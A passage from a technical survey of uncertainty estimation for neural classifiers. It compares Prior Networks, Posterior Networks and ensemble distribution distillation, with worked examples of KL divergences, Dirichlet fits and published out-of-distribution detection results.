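A familiar but ambiguous input should get a sharp peak in the middle of the simplex, because the network has seen many such inputs and their labels vary. No single target has a peak there, so it has to come from averaging over conflicting labels. Whether it does depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

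### Forward and reverse KL on a noisy input

Suppose there are two classes, and a familiar kind of input has each label half the time. With β = 100, the target is Dir(101,1) for half of these inputs and Dir(1,101) for the other half.

The 2018 method minimises the forward KL divergence, D(target‖network). Averaging this over the labels is equivalent, up to a constant, to using one target whose density is the average of the two densities. That target has a peak at each end of the segment and almost nothing in between. The closest Dirichlet by forward KL is Dir(0.21, 0.21), which also concentrates its mass at both ends. It describes something like a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when it should describe a fair coin that has been tossed many times.

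The 2019 method minimises the reverse divergence, D(network‖target), which averages the logarithms of the target densities. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is Σ(αₖ − 1) ln pₖ plus a term that does not depend on p, so averaging the logarithms averages the parameters. The combined target is Dir(51,51), which has a single narrow peak at (0.5, 0.5).

| Input | Best output | α₀ | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
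|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, always the first label | Dir(101, 1) | 102 | 0.004 | −3.63 |
| Familiar, labels split evenly, forward KL | Dir(0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 | 0.457 | −1.92 |
| Familiar, labels split evenly, reverse KL | Dir(51, 51) | 102 | 0.005 | −1.59 |
| OOD | Dir(1, 1) | 2 | 0.193 | 0 |

*Mutual information and differential entropy in nats.*

Under forward KL, the noisy familiar input has more than twice the mutual information of an OOD input, so a detector based on mutual information would flag the wrong one. Differential entropy still ranks the two correctly because it falls when probability mass concentrates at the ends.

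This probably explains an odd result from 2018. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to MNIST digits, in training and testing, and used a forward-KL network to tell the digits from OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Differential entropy gave an AUROC of 0.998, but mutual information gave 0.223, far worse than chance, though it had given 0.995 without the noise.

The correction worked as intended on an artificial problem with three overlapping classes, where Malinin and Gales drew the OOD training examples from a thin shell around the data. With forward KL, mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. With reverse KL, it was low throughout the data and high outside it. Reverse KL also lowered the classification error rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for a standard network and 6.6% for an ensemble of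 five. On CIFAR-100, the error rate was 28.1% with reverse KL and 30.4% for a standard network; Malinin and Gales give no figure for forward KL.

Malinin and Gales recommend forward KL when samples from the right second-order distribution are available for each input, as they are with an ensemble. It fails here because the only samples are class labels.

Even with the corrected target, β fixes α₀ at 102 for a familiar input, whether the training set contains ten such inputs or ten million, so α₀ is not a count of anything. Shen, Ryu and colleagues prove in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that several evidential losses share a fixed target of this kind. A Prior Network can learn a boundary between the two sets of images it was trained on, rather than a count.

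### The choice of OOD examples

That boundary is more useful the more closely the OOD training images resemble those the network will receive in use. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the true OOD distribution is unknown and that nobody can sample from it. They suggest generating artificial points at the edge of the data or using another dataset.

Using another dataset as the OOD training examples often works. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD examples, the reverse-KL network of Malinin and Gales reached an AUROC of 0.982 on SVHN house numbers, compared with 0.895 for the ensemble. But with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and TinyImageNet as the OOD examples, its AUROC was 1.000 on photographs of scenes and only 0.578 on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble reached 0.765. Malinin and Gales attribute the failure to the classifier and the OOD training data, not to the loss.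 That may well be right, but users still have to choose the OOD data in advance.

Charpentier and colleagues trained reverse-KL Prior Networks on MNIST digits, once with random noise as the OOD examples and once with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They tested the networks on clothing and handwritten Japanese characters. They also tested both kinds of image with pixel values left between 0 and 255, although the training images had values between 0 and 1. Their score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is also 1 for a perfect ranking but has a chance level that depends on the mix of inputs.

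| OOD examples in training | Characters | Clothing | Characters, unscaled | Clothing, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Clothing | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

*Area under the precision–recall curve, using α₀ as the score.*

Training on clothing made detection of clothing perfect and improved detection of characters somewhat. It did not improve detection of unscaled characters, which are as far from the training digits as anything in the test. The same pattern appears in colour photographs. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Prior Network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN images as OOD examples, scored 0.999 on SVHN but 0.596 on photographs of celebrities' faces. An ensemble scored 0.742 on the faces.

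The architecture matters too. Shen and colleagues noticed that later papers got much worse results from Prior Networks than the original papers had. Their own reproduction on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.726 on SVHN, compared with 0.982 originally. They traced the difference to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each unit's activations by their mean and variance over a batch of images. They trained two standard image networks with and without these layers, using CIFAR-100 as the OOD examples, and OOD detection was better without them. They do not establish why, but familiar and OOD images may affect each other's rescaling during training in a way that no longer holds at test time.

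Prior Networks suit cases where the designer can produce the unfamiliar inputs at will, such as adversarial examples. Malinin and Gales generated these during training and gave them a target that favours the correct class but is much wider than the target for a natural image. To escape detection, an attacker must then change the predicted class without changing the overall level of the logits. After 1,000 steps of an attack designed to do this on CIFAR-10, a combined measure of the attacker's success was 0.25, compared with the maximum of 0.5 for standard, adversarially trained and dropout networks. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller.

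### Evidence from nearby training points

Charpentier and colleagues object that a finite set of examples cannot represent everything outside the training data. They add that nothing limits the α₀ a Prior Network may output for an input of a kind it has never seen. A Posterior Network limits the evidence by construction, in three steps:

1. An encoder, which is an ordinary network without its last layer, maps the input x to a short vector z of learned features, the latent vector.
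2. A density model for each class k gives q(z | k), the density of that class's training examples around z.
3. The network multiplies this density by the number of training examples in the class, Nₖ, and adds 1:

αₖ = 1 + Nₖ · q(z | k)

The product is called a pseudo-count. It takes the place of the evidence in evidential deep learning.

The density models are normalising flows. A flow starts from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and passes it through a series of invertible functions, tracking how much each one stretches the space. The resulting density can have a complicated shape, but it still integrates to 1. The pseudo-counts for class k therefore integrate to Nₖ over the latent space, so raising them near the training examples lowers them somewhere else. This is how the method is supposed to give unfamiliar inputs low confidence without training on any.

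Suppose a one-dimensional latent space contains two classes of 500 examples each. Class A has a normal density centred at 0, class B has one centred at 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Position z | Pseudo-counts (A, B) | Dirichlet | Probability of A | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199.5, 0.07 | Dir(200.5, 1.07) | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 27.0, 27.0 | Dir(28.0, 28.0) | 0.500 | 0.009 |
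| 10 | 0.00, 0.00 | Dir(1.0, 1.0) | 0.500 | 0.193 |

The inputs at 2 and 10 get the same prediction, the first because it lies between two groups of training examples and the second because it lies far from both. Evidential training was meant to separate these two cases, and here the separation follows from the arithmetic.

The loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet, minus the Dirichlet's entropy times a small weight (10⁻⁵ in the experiments). The encoder and flows train together. Charpentier and colleagues tested the parts separately on Sensorless Drive, a table of measurements from electric motors, leaving two of its eleven classes out of training as OOD data. The full model had an accuracy of 98% and an OOD score of 0.887, again measured by precision and recall. The score fell to 0.718 when they trained the flows only after finishing the encoder, and to 0.312 when they removed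 the flows and let the network output the parameters directly.

That last drop is weak evidence for the density model because accuracy also fell, to 55%, and it is hard to judge what the flows contribute in a network that has not learned the classes. Shen and colleagues tested density models and OOD training examples on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against a baseline that outputs its parameters directly and trains on an equivalent loss. Neither gave a clear advantage.

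### A density is not a count

To turn a density into a count, one must multiply it by a volume, but the formula for αₖ has no volume in it. In effect, it uses a window of size 1 in whatever units the encoder produces. If the encoder shrank each class in the example to a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at the centre of class A would be ten times as high, and the pseudo-count there would be 1,995, even though the class has only 500 examples.

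Training favours tighter class clusters in latent space, because more evidence for the correct class lowers the loss and the entropy term is too weak to prevent the tightening. Charpentier and colleagues place a batch normalisation layer after the encoder, which made training more stable. The layer fixes the overall spread of each latent coordinate, but the classes can still tighten within that spread.

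The number of latent dimensions has a larger effect. A standard normal density has a peak of 0.4 in one dimension and about 0.0001 in ten. In ten dimensions, a class of 500 examples would have a pseudo-count of only 0.05 at its centre, so even its most typical member would look almost completely unfamiliar. Charpentier and colleagues found that too many latent dimensions hurt performance.

The Natural Posterior Network deals with this by multiplying the density by an adjustable constant, the "certainty budget". Charpentier and colleagues found that making the budget depend on the number of dimensions helped. This is a sensible repair, but the total evidence is then a setting again, much as β is in a Prior Network. Their network also replaces the separate class densities with a single density for all the training data. A linear layer predicts the class probabilities χₖ from the same latent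 vector, and the two combine as

αₖ = 1 + n · χₖ, where n = budget × q(z)

One flow is cheaper than one per class, and the same design extends to regression and to predicting counts.

### Whether the density falls for unfamiliar inputs

Charpentier and colleagues prove that the evidence n vanishes far from the data, in the sense that it approaches zero when almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number. The proof assumes that the encoder uses ReLU units and that the rows of its linear pieces are independent. As the input grows, the encoder eventually behaves as a linear function, and the latent vector moves off to infinity. A density with total mass 1 and bounded slopes must approach zero there, so n does too. The same linear growth made an ordinary network overconfident, but here it moves the latent vector away from the training data.

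However, the theorem covers inputs of unlimited magnitude, whereas pixel values have a fixed range, so a photograph of a house number is no larger in magnitude than one of a cat. With α₀ as its measure of confidence, a Posterior Network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.993 on unscaled SVHN images, which roughly fit the theorem, and 0.777 on normally scaled ones. Using the network's highest predicted probability instead of α₀ gave a slightly better score on the normally scaled images, 0.802.

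For ordinary images, confidence depends entirely on where the encoder places them in the latent space. The pseudo-counts have a fixed total over that space, but any number of different images can share one latent position, so the total evidence over all possible inputs has no limit. Charpentier and colleagues had criticized the Prior Network for this, but their own network has the same problem.

Shen and colleagues looked for such overlap by training a Posterior Network with a two-dimensional latent space, which they could plot. The flow gave high uncertainty to the empty regions, as intended, but the encoder placed house numbers, clothing, TinyImageNet photographs and corrupted images in the same regions as the familiar images. They present this result under the heading that density models may fail in moderately many dimensions, but the experiment does not test that claim because it used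 only two. It shows that the encoder can make the method fail even where estimating a density is easy. The limit of two dimensions may also have pushed the encoder to discard more information than usual.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from larger latent spaces in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs, because it did not need them to tell a cat from a truck. A standard measure of distance in feature space gave an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

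Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they fitted a linear classifier to separate familiar features from OOD features, using examples of both, although a real detector would not have OOD examples to train on. Even this classifier could not separate the features cleanly on the harder OOD datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find a separation that a linear one misses, but the task is much harder for a density model without OOD examples than for either classifier.

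Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the distance measure by more than ten percentage points on average, but the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Choosing features therefore requires guessing what future inputs will be like, just as choosing OOD examples does. In a Posterior Network, the classification task determines the features, so Charpentier and colleagues expect a network trained to classify shapes to miss a change of colour. They regard unfamiliarity as relative to the task. That is reasonable if a change of colour cannot affect the right answer, but the same reasoning does not apply to the dogs, because every answer available to the network was wrong.

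Estimating the density of the raw pixels would avoid this loss of information, but flow models trained on pixels have failed to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN. That is why Charpentier and colleagues moved to learned features.

### Later density-based methods

Recent work keeps the basic design. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) reuses the Posterior Network construction, with one flow per class. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares a density for familiar inputs with a second density for outliers, so it still depends on some description of what outliers look like.

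Carlotti and colleagues change more. Their method sets

αₖ = prior + n · p(x) · P(k | x)

where n is the number of training examples, p(x) is the estimated density of inputs and P(k | x) is the output of a classifier. By Bayes' rule, n · p(x) · P(k | x) equals the class count times the class density, so with perfect estimates this is the Posterior Network's formula in another order. The practical difference is that the density model and the classifier train separately. The classifier can be of any kind, including a random forest, and it can no longer inflate the evidence by squeezing its features together. The evidence also grows with the size of the training set, as a measure of ignorance requires.

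Carlotti and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet converges to the true label probabilities as data accumulate, provided that both estimates converge to the truth. For photographs, it is doubtful that the density estimate does. The theorem also covers only inputs drawn from the training distribution, so it does not establish how low the estimated density will be for other inputs. They also omit the region's volume when they argue that a small region around x should contain about n · p(x) examples. The expected number is n · p(x) times that volume.

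## Teaching one network the spread of an ensemble

The developer of a Prior Network has to choose the total concentration of its targets, and a Posterior Network relies on a density estimate that can fail on photographs. Distribution distillation avoids both by training a single network to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions. The developer still has to train the whole ensemble, but only once. If disagreement among the ensemble's members is a poor measure of ignorance, a network that reproduces it perfectly will measure ignorance equally poorly.

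### What averaging discards

Distillation is older than this idea. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, train a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher", which may be one large network or an ensemble. With an ensemble, they average the members' probability vectors for each input and minimise the cross-entropy between that average p̄ and the student's output q:

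loss = −Σ p̄ₖ ln qₖ

Distillation preserves most of the ensemble's accuracy. In a speech recognition experiment, ten networks together classified 61.1% of short audio frames correctly. A single network the same size as each of the ten reached 58.9% when trained on the labels and 60.8% when trained by distillation.

The average does not preserve disagreement. Here are two ensembles of three members each, for a problem with three classes:

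| Ensemble | Members | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 1.099 | 1.089 | 0.010 |
| B | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 1.099 | 0.639 | 0.460 |

*All uncertainties in nats.*

The members of A all spread their probability across the classes, which indicates an ambiguous input. Each member of B puts most of its probability on one class, but the favored class differs between members. Both averages are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the student gets the same target in both cases. Training it on each member's output separately would not help, because cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average of the three losses equals the loss for the average vector. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a student trained this way captures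 the ensemble's total uncertainty but not its epistemic part.

### Fitting a Dirichlet to the members

Malinin and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 that changes the student's output and its loss:

1. Train M networks from different random starting weights. They used 100 in most experiments.
2. Run every training input through all the members and store the M probability vectors.
3. Train a new network that outputs a Dirichlet, with αₖ = exp(zₖ) as in a Prior Network, to make the stored vectors as probable as possible.

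Step 3 is maximum-likelihood estimation. Write πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ for the probability that member m gives to class k, and Lₖ for the average of ln πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ over the members. The loss for one input is the negative logarithm of the Dirichlet density, averaged over the members:

loss = −ln Γ(α₀) + Σ ln Γ(αₖ) − Σ (αₖ − 1) Lₖ

Training averages this over the inputs. It does not use the class labels, so any input the ensemble can run on will work, labelled or not.

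Setting the derivative with respect to αₖ to zero gives the condition for the best fit:

ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) = Lₖ

The left side is the mean of ln pₖ under the Dirichlet, so the best Dirichlet matches the ensemble's average log-probability for each class. The fit depends only on these averages, which are enough to tell A from B. Every Lₖ is −1.108 in A and −1.609 in B, because the low probabilities in B lower the average logarithm more than the high ones raise it. The best fits are Dir(35.4, 35.4, 35.4) for A and Dir(0.81, 0.81, 0.81) for B.

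The fit for A has a mutual information of 0.009, close to the ensemble's 0.010. The fit for B has 0.311, well below the ensemble's 0.460, because no Dirichlet can put three separate peaks where B's members are. Even a student that minimises the loss perfectly can therefore give the wrong value for its teacher's epistemic uncertainty.

The logarithms also cause a practical problem when a computer rounds a member's probability to zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Malinin and colleagues avoid this by mixing one part in ten thousand of the uniform vector into every stored vector.

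Maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the ensemble's predictions to the student's Dirichlet. Forward KL failed with the class labels used to train Prior Networks. But when all the ensemble members predict nearly uniform class probabilities for an ambiguous input, their predictions provide samples near the centre of the simplex, so the student can learn a sharp peak there.

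### Starting at a high temperature

On training images, the members' predictions usually lie close to the corner for the correct class. The untrained student's Dirichlet has little mass near the corners, so the two distributions barely overlap, which makes the divergence between them hard to minimise. Malinin and colleagues increase the overlap by dividing the logits of both the members and the student by a temperature T. Logits of (10, 0, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.9999 at T = 1 and 0.58 at T = 10. A high temperature moves the members' predictions towards the centre, where the student's Dirichlet starts. It also moves them closer to one another, so a sharp Dirichlet fits them better.

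If the temperature T stayed high, the student would learn the wrong spread. Training therefore lowers T gradually until the members' predictions return to their original values, which is called temperature annealing. For CIFAR-10, T stayed at 10 for the first 30 epochs, fell steadily to 1 over the next 30, and stayed at 1 for the last 30.

Malinin and colleagues found this schedule necessary on all three of their image datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method needed a starting temperature of at least 5, and starting above 10 brought no significant gain. The averaging student worked best at a fixed temperature of 2.5, and annealing made its classification worse.

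An ensemble of twenty members was a better teacher than one of five, but adding more members beyond twenty gave no clear gain. This is plausible given the loss, because extra members only make the K averages Lₖ more precise.

### Three spirals and a ring

The first test used artificial two-dimensional data, where the uncertainty can be plotted at every point. The data form three spiral arms, one per class, which get noisier and further apart with distance from the centre. Malinin and colleagues trained 100 small networks on 3,000 points, 1,000 per arm, and then distilled them into one network.

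The single networks misclassified 13.21% of test points on average, the ensemble 12.37%, the averaging student 12.39% and the distribution student 12.47%. Learning the spread therefore barely reduced accuracy. Near the data, the distribution student also separated the two kinds of uncertainty as the ensemble did, with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty where the arms overlap.

Far from the data, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was high, but the student's map had patches of low epistemic uncertainty. As with the evidential loss, nothing in the training constrained the output in this region.

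Malinin and colleagues then sampled points from a thick ring far from the spirals, ran the ensemble on them, and added the results to the student's training data. The patches disappeared, and the error rose only to 12.50%. Lindqvist and colleagues took a similar precaution when they distilled an ensemble that predicts a noisy curve. The ensemble had trained on inputs between −3 and 3, but they trained the student on the ensemble's outputs for inputs between −5 and 5.

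Unlike a Prior Network, this method does not need the additional inputs to be labeled as unfamiliar, because the ensemble provides the target. If the ensemble's members agree on an additional input, the student learns that they agree, so a mixed or badly chosen set of inputs does less harm. The set still has to include inputs on which the members disagree as they will in use. A ring of points around the data is easy to construct in two dimensions, but there is no obvious equivalent for photographs.

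Additional inputs also help because the ensemble's members barely disagree on their training images. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* that large networks fit these images almost perfectly, so the members' outputs are nearly identical. A student trained only on these images therefore learns very little about how the members disagree, even on new images of the same kind. If the members agreed exactly, the Dirichlet loss would have no minimum, because the likelihood would keep rising as α₀ grew.

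Nam and colleagues therefore alter each training image slightly before distillation. They pick a random member and a random combination of its output probabilities, then move the image a small step in the direction that changes this combination fastest. The members' outputs differ much more on the altered images. Their student had several sub-networks, each trained to copy one member. Using the altered images made the sub-networks more diverse and improved the student's uncertainty estimates. The method should also work for a Dirichlet student, since the problem lies in the training inputs, but they did not test this.

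Choosing different inputs does not help if the teachers hardly disagree on any of them. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports this problem in networks that identify a hundred internet services from encrypted traffic. The distribution student was the worst of the compared models at detecting unknown services. But the ensemble detected them hardly better than its average member, with a difference in AUROC of at most 0.015, so there was little epistemic uncertainty for the student to learn. The study therefore does not treat the result as refuting the method.

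### The image experiments of 2019

Malinin and colleagues then ran experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. For simplicity, they used VGG-16, an image network already dated in 2019. The results are best read as a first demonstration rather than a guide to current error rates.

| Dataset | Single network | Ensemble of 100 | Averaging student | Distribution student | Distribution student, extra images |
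|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 28.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.6 | 37.3 |

*Classification error in per cent. The extra images came from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 student and from CIFAR-10 for the other two.*

On CIFAR-10, the distribution student kept less than half of the ensemble's improvement over a single network, while the averaging student kept nearly three quarters. In discussing the spirals, Malinin and colleagues suggest that learning the spread as well as the average takes more capacity. Lindqvist and colleagues also saw a slight loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and describe it as a trade-off between the two tasks. The results on the other two datasets do not fit this explanation well, since the distribution student matched the averaging student on CIFAR-100 and did slightly better on TinyImageNet.

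The distribution student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for a single network, 8.2 for the averaging student and 4.9 for the distribution student. The ensemble's gap was only 1.2 points.

The unfamiliar images for OOD detection came from several sources, including LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The table gives the AUROC for LSUN, first with total uncertainty as the score and then with epistemic uncertainty. Single networks and averaging students provide only total uncertainty.

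| Familiar data | Single network | Averaging student | Ensemble | Distribution student | Distribution student, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 0.945 / 0.944 | 0.915 / 0.922 | 0.944 / 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.824 / 0.884 | 0.806 / 0.838 | 0.836 / 0.865 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.675 | 0.687 | 0.697 / 0.693 | 0.696 / 0.704 | 0.692 / 0.703 |

*AUROC for detecting LSUN photographs: total / epistemic uncertainty.*

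The clearest success is on CIFAR-100, where the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty gives an AUROC of 0.884. The student reaches 0.838 without extra images and 0.865 with them. The averaging student does worse than a single network unless it also gets the extra images, which raise its AUROC to 0.806. So part of the gain comes from the extra images, and the rest comes from information about how much the ensemble's members disagree.

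Dirichlet students have done worse in later comparisons. In *Hydra*, Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020) distilled an ensemble of 50 networks on CIFAR-10. The ensemble classified 92.3% of test images correctly, the averaging student 89.3% and the distribution student 87.3%. In *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor results of Dirichlet students partly to instability in learning the parameters. They tested the version from *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021), which modifies the loss for problems with many classes. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 67.6%, compared with 81.4% for the teachers and 79.3% for a set of smaller networks that each copied one teacher. However, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 7.4 points, compared with 12.9 for the smaller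 networks.

### Where total uncertainty detects more

In the CIFAR-10 row of the table, total uncertainty detects OOD images as well as epistemic uncertainty does for the ensemble, and slightly better for the student with extra images. This is unexpected, because epistemic uncertainty should be the better score for OOD detection. Malinin and colleagues explain that the labels of these image datasets contain little noise. With so little noise, nearly all uncertainty is epistemic, so the two scores should rank images in almost the same order.

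That explains a tie, but not the results for another architecture. Malinin and colleagues also trained ensembles of WideResNets, which are more accurate than VGG-16, and tested these on CIFAR-100 with several kinds of unfamiliar image:

| Unfamiliar images | Total | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.845 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.846 | 0.795 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.870 | 0.818 |
| LSUN | 0.827 | 0.788 |

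*AUROC for an ensemble of WideResNets, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.*

Total uncertainty does better in every comparison, by four to five points. With VGG-16 and the same familiar data, epistemic uncertainty did better by about five points on TinyImageNet and six on LSUN. The label noise in CIFAR-100 is the same for both architectures, so it cannot have caused the reversal. On TinyImageNet, the epistemic uncertainty of the WideResNet ensemble scored 0.818, lower than the 0.839 for the total uncertainty of one of its members.

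Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures or ways of building the ensemble could give a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and these figures show how much the architecture matters. Even a distilled student that copied the WideResNet ensemble perfectly would score worse on OOD detection using its epistemic uncertainty than using its total uncertainty.

### Why the student is more uncertain than its teacher

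Malinin and colleagues also compared the amounts of uncertainty, which the AUROC doesn't measure. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the distribution student's uncertainty values were distributed much like the ensemble's, with a somewhat longer tail of high values. On unfamiliar images, they were consistently higher than the ensemble's. Extra training images brought the distribution of epistemic uncertainty closer to the ensemble's in shape, but the values remained too high, and total and aleatoric uncertainty rose further. The averaging student mostly had too little total uncertainty on unfamiliar images.

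Malinin and colleagues attribute the excess to a combination of two causes. On unfamiliar images, the members' predictions may form several clusters or a crescent, shapes that no Dirichlet can match. Minimising forward KL then tends to produce a Dirichlet wide enough to cover all the predictions.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose there are ten classes and two ensemble members. One member splits nearly all its probability 80:20 between the first two classes, and the other splits it 20:80. Both give each of the remaining eight classes a probability of 0.0001.

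| Second-order distribution | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two members | 0.701 | 0.508 | 0.193 |
| Dirichlet with maximum likelihood | 1.276 | 1.013 | 0.262 |
| Dirichlet with the same mean and spread | 0.701 | 0.484 | 0.217 |

*All values in nats. "Spread" means the variance of the first two classes' probabilities.*

The members agree that eight of the classes are almost impossible, but disagree about the other two. A Dirichlet cannot express both facts, because α₀ sets the spread in every direction. To hold eight probabilities steady at 0.0001, it would need an α₀ far above 10,000, and then it could not represent the disagreement about the other two. The maximum-likelihood fit is a compromise, with an α₀ of 8.8 and a parameter of about 0.15 for each of the eight unlikely classes. Its mean gives these classes a combined probability of 0.135, compared with 0.0008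 from the members. All three measures of uncertainty rise, as they did in the experiments, and the aleatoric part rises most.

The last row of the table suggests that the mismatch here comes more from the loss than from the Dirichlet. A Dirichlet with the right mean and the right spread for the two disputed classes comes much closer to the ensemble. Maximum likelihood does not produce this Dirichlet because the loss depends on log-probabilities, which give great weight to classes that hardly affect the prediction. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) fits Dirichlets by matching means and variances, with maximum likelihood as an optional refinement. But it fits them directly to an ensemble's predictions for each input, so it still needs the M forward passes.

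The student can also understate the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, as the fit to ensemble B did. Tran and colleagues found the same on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where mutual information averaged 0.106 for the ensemble and only 0.028 for the distribution student. On MNIST, they report a student value of 0.116 and an ensemble value of about 0.00001. The student value is doubtful, because elsewhere they report an average difference of about 0.00003 between the two on the same images.

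*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that a Dirichlet student distilled from a language model became more uncertain on unfamiliar text, as it should, but its aleatoric uncertainty again rose too readily, slightly more than its epistemic uncertainty. Such a student can still detect unfamiliar inputs, because they still rank as more uncertain than familiar ones. It is less useful for deciding whether collecting more data would help.

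Some of the mismatch may come from distillation itself rather than from the use of Dirichlet distributions. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students in ordinary distillation often predict very differently from their teachers, even when the students have enough capacity to match them exactly.

In *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, Vadera, Jalain and Marlin (2020) trained a student to output the average prediction and a separate estimate of the teachers' expected entropy, rather than a second-order distribution. Together, the two outputs give the mutual information. They compared this student with a Dirichlet student, using about 100,000 networks sampled during training as teachers. On CIFAR-10, the direct estimate of expected entropy was off by 0.146 on average and the Dirichlet's by 0.328. The gap was smaller on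 two MNIST problems, where the direct estimate was off by 0.069 and 0.086, and the Dirichlet's by 0.105 and 0.106.

The direct student was also better at OOD detection in 75% of the settings they tried. With epistemic uncertainty as the score and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC on LSUN was 0.767, compared with 0.713 for the Dirichlet student and 0.752 for the teachers. The comparison may understate how well the original Dirichlet method can perform, because Vadera and colleagues had to adapt it when they could not feasibly store the predictions of so many teachers. Their student outputs two numbers that summarise the teachers' disagreement, but these do not show which classes the teachers disagree about.

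## Students for many classes and for other shapes of disagreement

The extra weight that maximum likelihood gives to unlikely classes distorts the student's Dirichlet when there are ten classes, and can stop the student from learning at all when there are a thousand. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) could not get training to begin converging for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, or for a translation task with 40,000 possible outputs. They kept the Dirichlet and changed the loss. Other researchers have replaced the Dirichlet because it cannot reproduce separate clusters of predictions.

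### Why unlikely classes dominate

Write Lₖ, as before, for the members' average log-probability for class k. The gradient of the maximum-likelihood loss for logit zₖ is

αₖ (ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) − Lₖ)

For cross-entropy, the gradient is simply the student's probability for class k minus the ensemble's average probability.

Ryabinin and colleagues compare the gradients of cross-entropy and maximum likelihood for an untrained student that outputs a flat Dirichlet. Suppose there are a thousand classes, and the ensemble gives one of them a probability of 0.9999 and splits the rest equally. Cross-entropy gives the likely class a gradient of −0.999 and each unlikely class 0.001, so the likely class counts as much as the other 999 together. Maximum likelihood gives the likely class −7.5 and each unlikely class 8.6, so the unlikely classes together outweigh the likely one by more than a thousand to one,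 compared with 27 to one with ten classes. The logits depend on shared weights, so training mostly adjusts the network to the unlikely classes.

The logarithm in Lₖ is again the cause, because it makes the difference between one in a million and one in ten million as large as the difference between 0.5 and 0.05.

Confident mistakes also make training unstable, because αₖ multiplies the gradient. If the student puts nearly all of a total concentration of 90,000 on a wrong class, the gradient for that class is about 1.45 million, whereas the cross-entropy gradient never exceeds 1.

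### Fitting the target first

The new method first summarises the ensemble's predictions for each input as a Dirichlet, the "proxy target", and then trains the student to match it:

1. Average the members' probability vectors to get p̄.
2. Measure the disagreement, R = Σ p̄ₖ (ln p̄ₖ − Lₖ), which is the mean KL divergence from the average to the members.
3. Set the concentration to c = (K − 1) / (2R), so that it is high where the members agree.
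4. Use βₖ = c·p̄ₖ + 1 as the target's parameters.
5. Train the student, with αₖ = exp(zₖ) + 1, to minimise the reverse KL divergence, D(student‖target).

Step 3 is close to what you get by solving the earlier approximation I ≈ (K − 1)/(2(α₀ + 1)) for the concentration α₀ and replacing the mutual information I with R.

Reverse KL works here because, up to a constant, it equals

c · E[−Σ p̄ₖ ln pₖ] + D(student‖flat Dirichlet)

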